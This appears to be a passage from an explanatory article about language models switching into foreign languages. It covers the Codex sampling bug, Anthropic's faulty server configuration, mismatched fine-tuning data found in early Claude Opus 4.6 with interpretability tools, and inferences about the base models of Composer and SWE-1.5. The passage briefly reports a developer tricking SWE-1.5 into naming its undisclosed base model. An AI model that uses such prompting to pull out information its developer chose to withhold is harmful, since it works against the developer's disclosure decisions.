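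Once the software has picked the Korean word 제거, the rest of the answer can stay in Korean even if every later token is normal. A fault in one or two tokens can therefore produce a whole foreign sentence that continues some distance past the fault.

A faulty constraint could also cause a switch more directly, by banning the English word the model was about to write and leaving a foreign one as the best permitted candidate. The team blamed the unfamiliar sequence, so its description fits the indirect route better. Either route might also explain some of the accuracy QwQ lost when Li and colleagues blocked English in its Chinese reasoning.

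### Faulty servers at Anthropic

Six weeks before the Codex report, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explained why its Claude models had given worse responses in August and early September. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. On 25 August it deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A setting meant to make the software faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. As a result, Claude could put Thai or Chinese characters into its response to an English prompt, or make obvious syntax errors in code.

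Anthropic's example was the Thai greeting สวัสดี ("hello") in the middle of an English response. Unlike the Korean in the Codex answer, the greeting added nothing to the response's meaning, as one would expect if the error raised the probability of tokens more or less regardless of the text. The syntax errors also fit this explanation, because a stray bracket isn't a translation either.

Anthropic's usual safeguard, top-p sampling, could not have caught these tokens. The software considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 99% or 99.9%, which removes nearly all the tokens that don't belong in a sentence. But if an error has given a Thai word a high probability, the software keeps it.

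The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic did not publish the share of users or requests affected. It wrote only that a small subset of people who asked questions in English might have seen such text. The 16% figure it published is for a different fault, which sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and covers only the worst hour on 31 August.

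Customers who used the same Claude models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services did not have the problem. This helps locate the cause, because only the servers differed. QwQ's users had noticed a similar difference between services in late 2024, but could not tell whether it came from the software, the settings or chance.

A third fault was in how the serving software picked the next token, which requires finding the most probable candidates among scores spread over many chips. Anthropic used a fast approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. If an English word has a probability of 99% and its Chinese equivalent 0.2%, dropping the English word raises the Chinese word's chance from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5, because it then has a fifth of the remaining probability.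 Anthropic confirmed this fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 but did not list foreign characters among its symptoms.

Anthropic took weeks to find the faults. Its tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right result. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults together produced a confusing mixture of complaints. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before it deploys new software. Such a check easily finds Thai in an English response but would probably miss a French or Spanish word, as Apollo's count of non-Latin tokens did.

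### Mismatched training examples in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic traced another set of switches to the training data. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the company reported that earlier versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. This happened during development, so Anthropic gave no share of users affected, and it gave no rate for its own tests.

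In one prompt printed in the card, the writer's mother is asleep in the next room while the writer is awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka and in despair. The early model replied in Russian. The researchers found signs of Russian in the model's internal activations before the word "vodka", from as early as the word "next". In a later test, they changed the drink to champagne and the model still answered in Russian, which confirmed that vodka was not the trigger.

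The researchers read the activations with several tools. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. At the word "sitting", it described the prompt as looking like broken English, probably translated from Russian. Another was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recurring patterns called features. A feature associated with Russia became active at the word "next".

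The same researchers later used a third tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It consists of two copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training reduces the average squared error

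L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. If an explanation omits something important, the second copy rebuilds the activation badly, and this pushes the first copy to write more informative explanations. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Their explanations still contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims which recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true.

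The researchers examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively, and counted the tokens whose explanations mentioned a language. In each conversation, mentions of the language of the eventual reply appeared long before the first foreign word, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the explanations were not naming languages at random. However, all five conversations ended in a switch, and the published analysis does not show how often the same signs appear in conversations that the model answers in English.

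Because these signs appeared before anything in the prompt could justify them, the researchers suspected that someone had translated non-English prompts in the supervised fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found matching examples.

A model trained on such examples can lower its training loss by recognising prompts translated from Russian and preparing to answer them in Russian. A few examples can have a large effect on a narrow class of prompts. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 English prompts with English responses and 100 translated prompts with Russian responses, and a turn of phrase typical of Russian occurs in 50 prompts of each kind. Half of the prompts with that phrase then have a Russian response, so the best prediction for the next such prompt is a 50% chance of Russian, although only about 1 in 1,000 examples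 is faulty. An effect limited to such prompts would explain why Anthropic saw the behaviour only in some of its test settings.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, refers to training data "that caused this", while the paper more cautiously describes the discovery as corroborating the hypothesis. The researchers did not report the decisive test, which would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples and see whether the switching stops. Still, they predicted an unusual defect from the model's activations and then found it, which would be a strange coincidence if the defect played no part. Neither the paper nor the system card describes a repair, though the card reports the switching only in earlier versions of the model.

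The finding strengthens one part of the data-vendor explanation for o1. Xiao had suggested that o1 learned to switch into Chinese from purchased reasoning examples, but it was hard to see how examples written in English could teach that. A translation mistake would explain it. If a vendor or an AI company translated Chinese questions into English but left the worked solutions in Chinese, the model would learn to reason in Chinese about English questions. This explanation doesn't require contractors to have written bad English, and anyone who read only the questions would miss the mistake.

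This doesn't show that the same thing happened with o1. Claude learned from the faulty examples to switch into at least five languages, and Anthropic did not trace the examples to any vendor. Claude also learned to reply in another language, whereas o1's display typically began in English and changed partway. Lin and Jurgens fine-tuned models on examples that mixed two languages and saw almost no increase in mixing, so fine-tuning on mixed text seems to work differently.

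The case does show that a user's prompt can trigger a switch even if it contains nothing in the other language. The English prompts to Claude contained no Russian, yet the model's response depended on their wording. This weakens an inference that users drew in January 2025, when Rishab Jain pointed out that his conversation with o1 contained no Chinese, which seemed to rule out anything he had written as the trigger.

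### Composer, SWE-1.5 and the language of the base model

Outsiders tried to use foreign text from two American coding models to work out what the models were made from. On 29 October 2025, two days before the Codex report, Anysphere released Composer for its Cursor editor, and Cognition released SWE-1.5 for its Windsurf editor.

Anysphere described Composer's training in some detail, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of thousands of simulated coding environments at once. Willison noticed in *Composer* that the company had not disclosed whether it built the model from scratch or from an existing open model. Sasha Rush, a researcher at the company, was asked about this directly on Hacker News and replied that "our primary focus is on RL post-training". Rush firmly denied a rumour that an earlier Cursor model, Cheetah, came from xAI's Grok, but he gave no such denial about a Chinese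 base for Composer.

It is unclear where the Chinese text appeared. The Menlo Ventures partner who commented on Composer referred to Chinese reasoning traces, while KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reported Chinese text in the code that Cursor generated. The two could have different causes, since code files often contain Chinese comments that a model has learned to imitate. Neither account gives an example or a rate.

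The clue to SWE-1.5's origin was a statement the model made about itself, not a switch of language. Cognition wrote that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning on top of "a leading open-source base model", which it did not name. According to *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*, a developer reportedly tricked the model into stating that it was built on GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). A model has no access to its own history, so its statements about its identity come from its training text and instructions. A model trained on another company's outputs can give that company's name even if it was not built on that company's model.

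KrASIA reported that Windsurf had confirmed the link to Z.ai, but the evidence it cited was a congratulatory repost of the launch announcement on X. Congratulations from a supplier would be a strong hint, but not a statement by Cognition. Willison remarked on the day of the launch that the company seemed unwilling to share the details. SWE-1.5 was therefore probably built on a Chinese model, but Cognition has not confirmed this.

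Anysphere has since been more open about its later models, starting with Composer 2, which is built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger, quoted by Dataconomy, called leaving Kimi out of the launch announcement "a miss". According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Anysphere used the model through the American company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial agreement. Cursor later wrote that Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi model and that 85% of the model's total computing went into further training. None of these statements is about the original Composer.

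The value of the Chinese traces as a clue depends on how much more often they would appear in a model with a Chinese base than in one without. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(Chinese traces | Chinese base) / P(Chinese traces | other base)

Before seeing any traces, an observer might reasonably put the probability that a small company's model has a Chinese base at 60%, because small companies could not afford to train a large model from scratch and several of the strongest open models in late 2025 were Chinese. If Chinese traces are twice as likely with a Chinese base, seeing them raises the probability to 75%. If they are equally likely either way, it stays at 60%. These figures are invented, but a Chinese base probably makes Chinese traces only modestly more likely, because o1 displayed Chinese, Mistral's first reasoning model mixed in Chinese during preliminary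 experiments, and early versions of Opus 4.6 replied in Chinese after training on faulty examples. Most of the observer's confidence would therefore come from the initial estimate.

Anysphere's heavy use of reinforcement learning also makes the language switching weaker evidence about Composer's base model, since the training could have strengthened a switching habit in any base. The tokenizer that Composer reportedly shares with DeepSeek's models remains the better clue. Outsiders could get stronger evidence from the switching by giving Composer and several open models the same English tasks and comparing how often each writes Chinese, provided that Cursor displays the trace itself and not a summary.

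### What the cases can tell us about o1

Where the cause has been established, the developers described foreign text in replies. The table also includes Composer, for which nobody has established a cause.

| Case | Where the text appeared | Languages named | Share affected | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Final answers | Korean | Under 0.25% of sessions | Bug in constrained sampling | Release began around 31 October 2025 |
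| Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, August and September 2025 | Responses | Thai, Chinese | Not published | Faulty server configuration | Reversed on 2 September 2025 |
| Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 | Responses | Russian, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese, Korean | Not published | Probably mismatched fine-tuning examples | Not described |
| Composer, October 2025 | Thinking, or code | Chinese | Not published | Unknown | Not described |

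With o1, users saw foreign text in the displayed reasoning but usually got an English answer. A serving fault could also produce this pattern. The same software generates both the reasoning and the answer, so a fault that corrupted tokens at random would affect a long reasoning trace far more often than a short answer, and most affected users would see an answer with no corrupted tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic did not report whether their faults also changed the language of the reasoning, and users of Codex and Claude could not have checked, because both companies show only summaries of it.

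A fault in the summariser alone could also have put foreign text on the screen while the trace and the answer stayed in English. Of the explanations from January 2025, the closest to this is the Slashdot commenter's suggestion of an unreliable language detector. OpenAI could determine whether this happened by comparing the stored traces with the summaries from the same conversations.

A temporary fault is less likely to be the main cause of the Chinese in the o1 models' displayed reasoning, because the reports of it apparently spanned about two months. By contrast, the foreign characters in Anthropic's models began on the day of a deployment and ended within nine days, when the company reversed it. A bug like the one in Codex could have lasted two months, but it would not explain the same behaviour in QwQ and in DeepSeek's models, which other companies built and ran with different software.

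The Korean sentence from Codex shows that a few misplaced tokens can make a model switch languages and still continue its argument correctly. Several users of o1 had been reassured that its foreign passages made sense in translation, and Li and colleagues went further, believing that QwQ switched strategically. Sense in translation rules out the kind of error that put a Thai greeting into Claude's responses, but it does not show that the model gained anything by switching.

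The Opus 4.6 case is the most useful precedent for investigating o1, because the search that confirmed the cause doesn't require reading activations. A program that identifies the language of each prompt and response can list every mismatched pair in a set of fine-tuning examples. For a reasoning model, it would have to check the worked solutions separately from the final answers, since a Chinese solution can end in the same number as an English one. OpenAI has the examples it trained o1 on and could run such a search.
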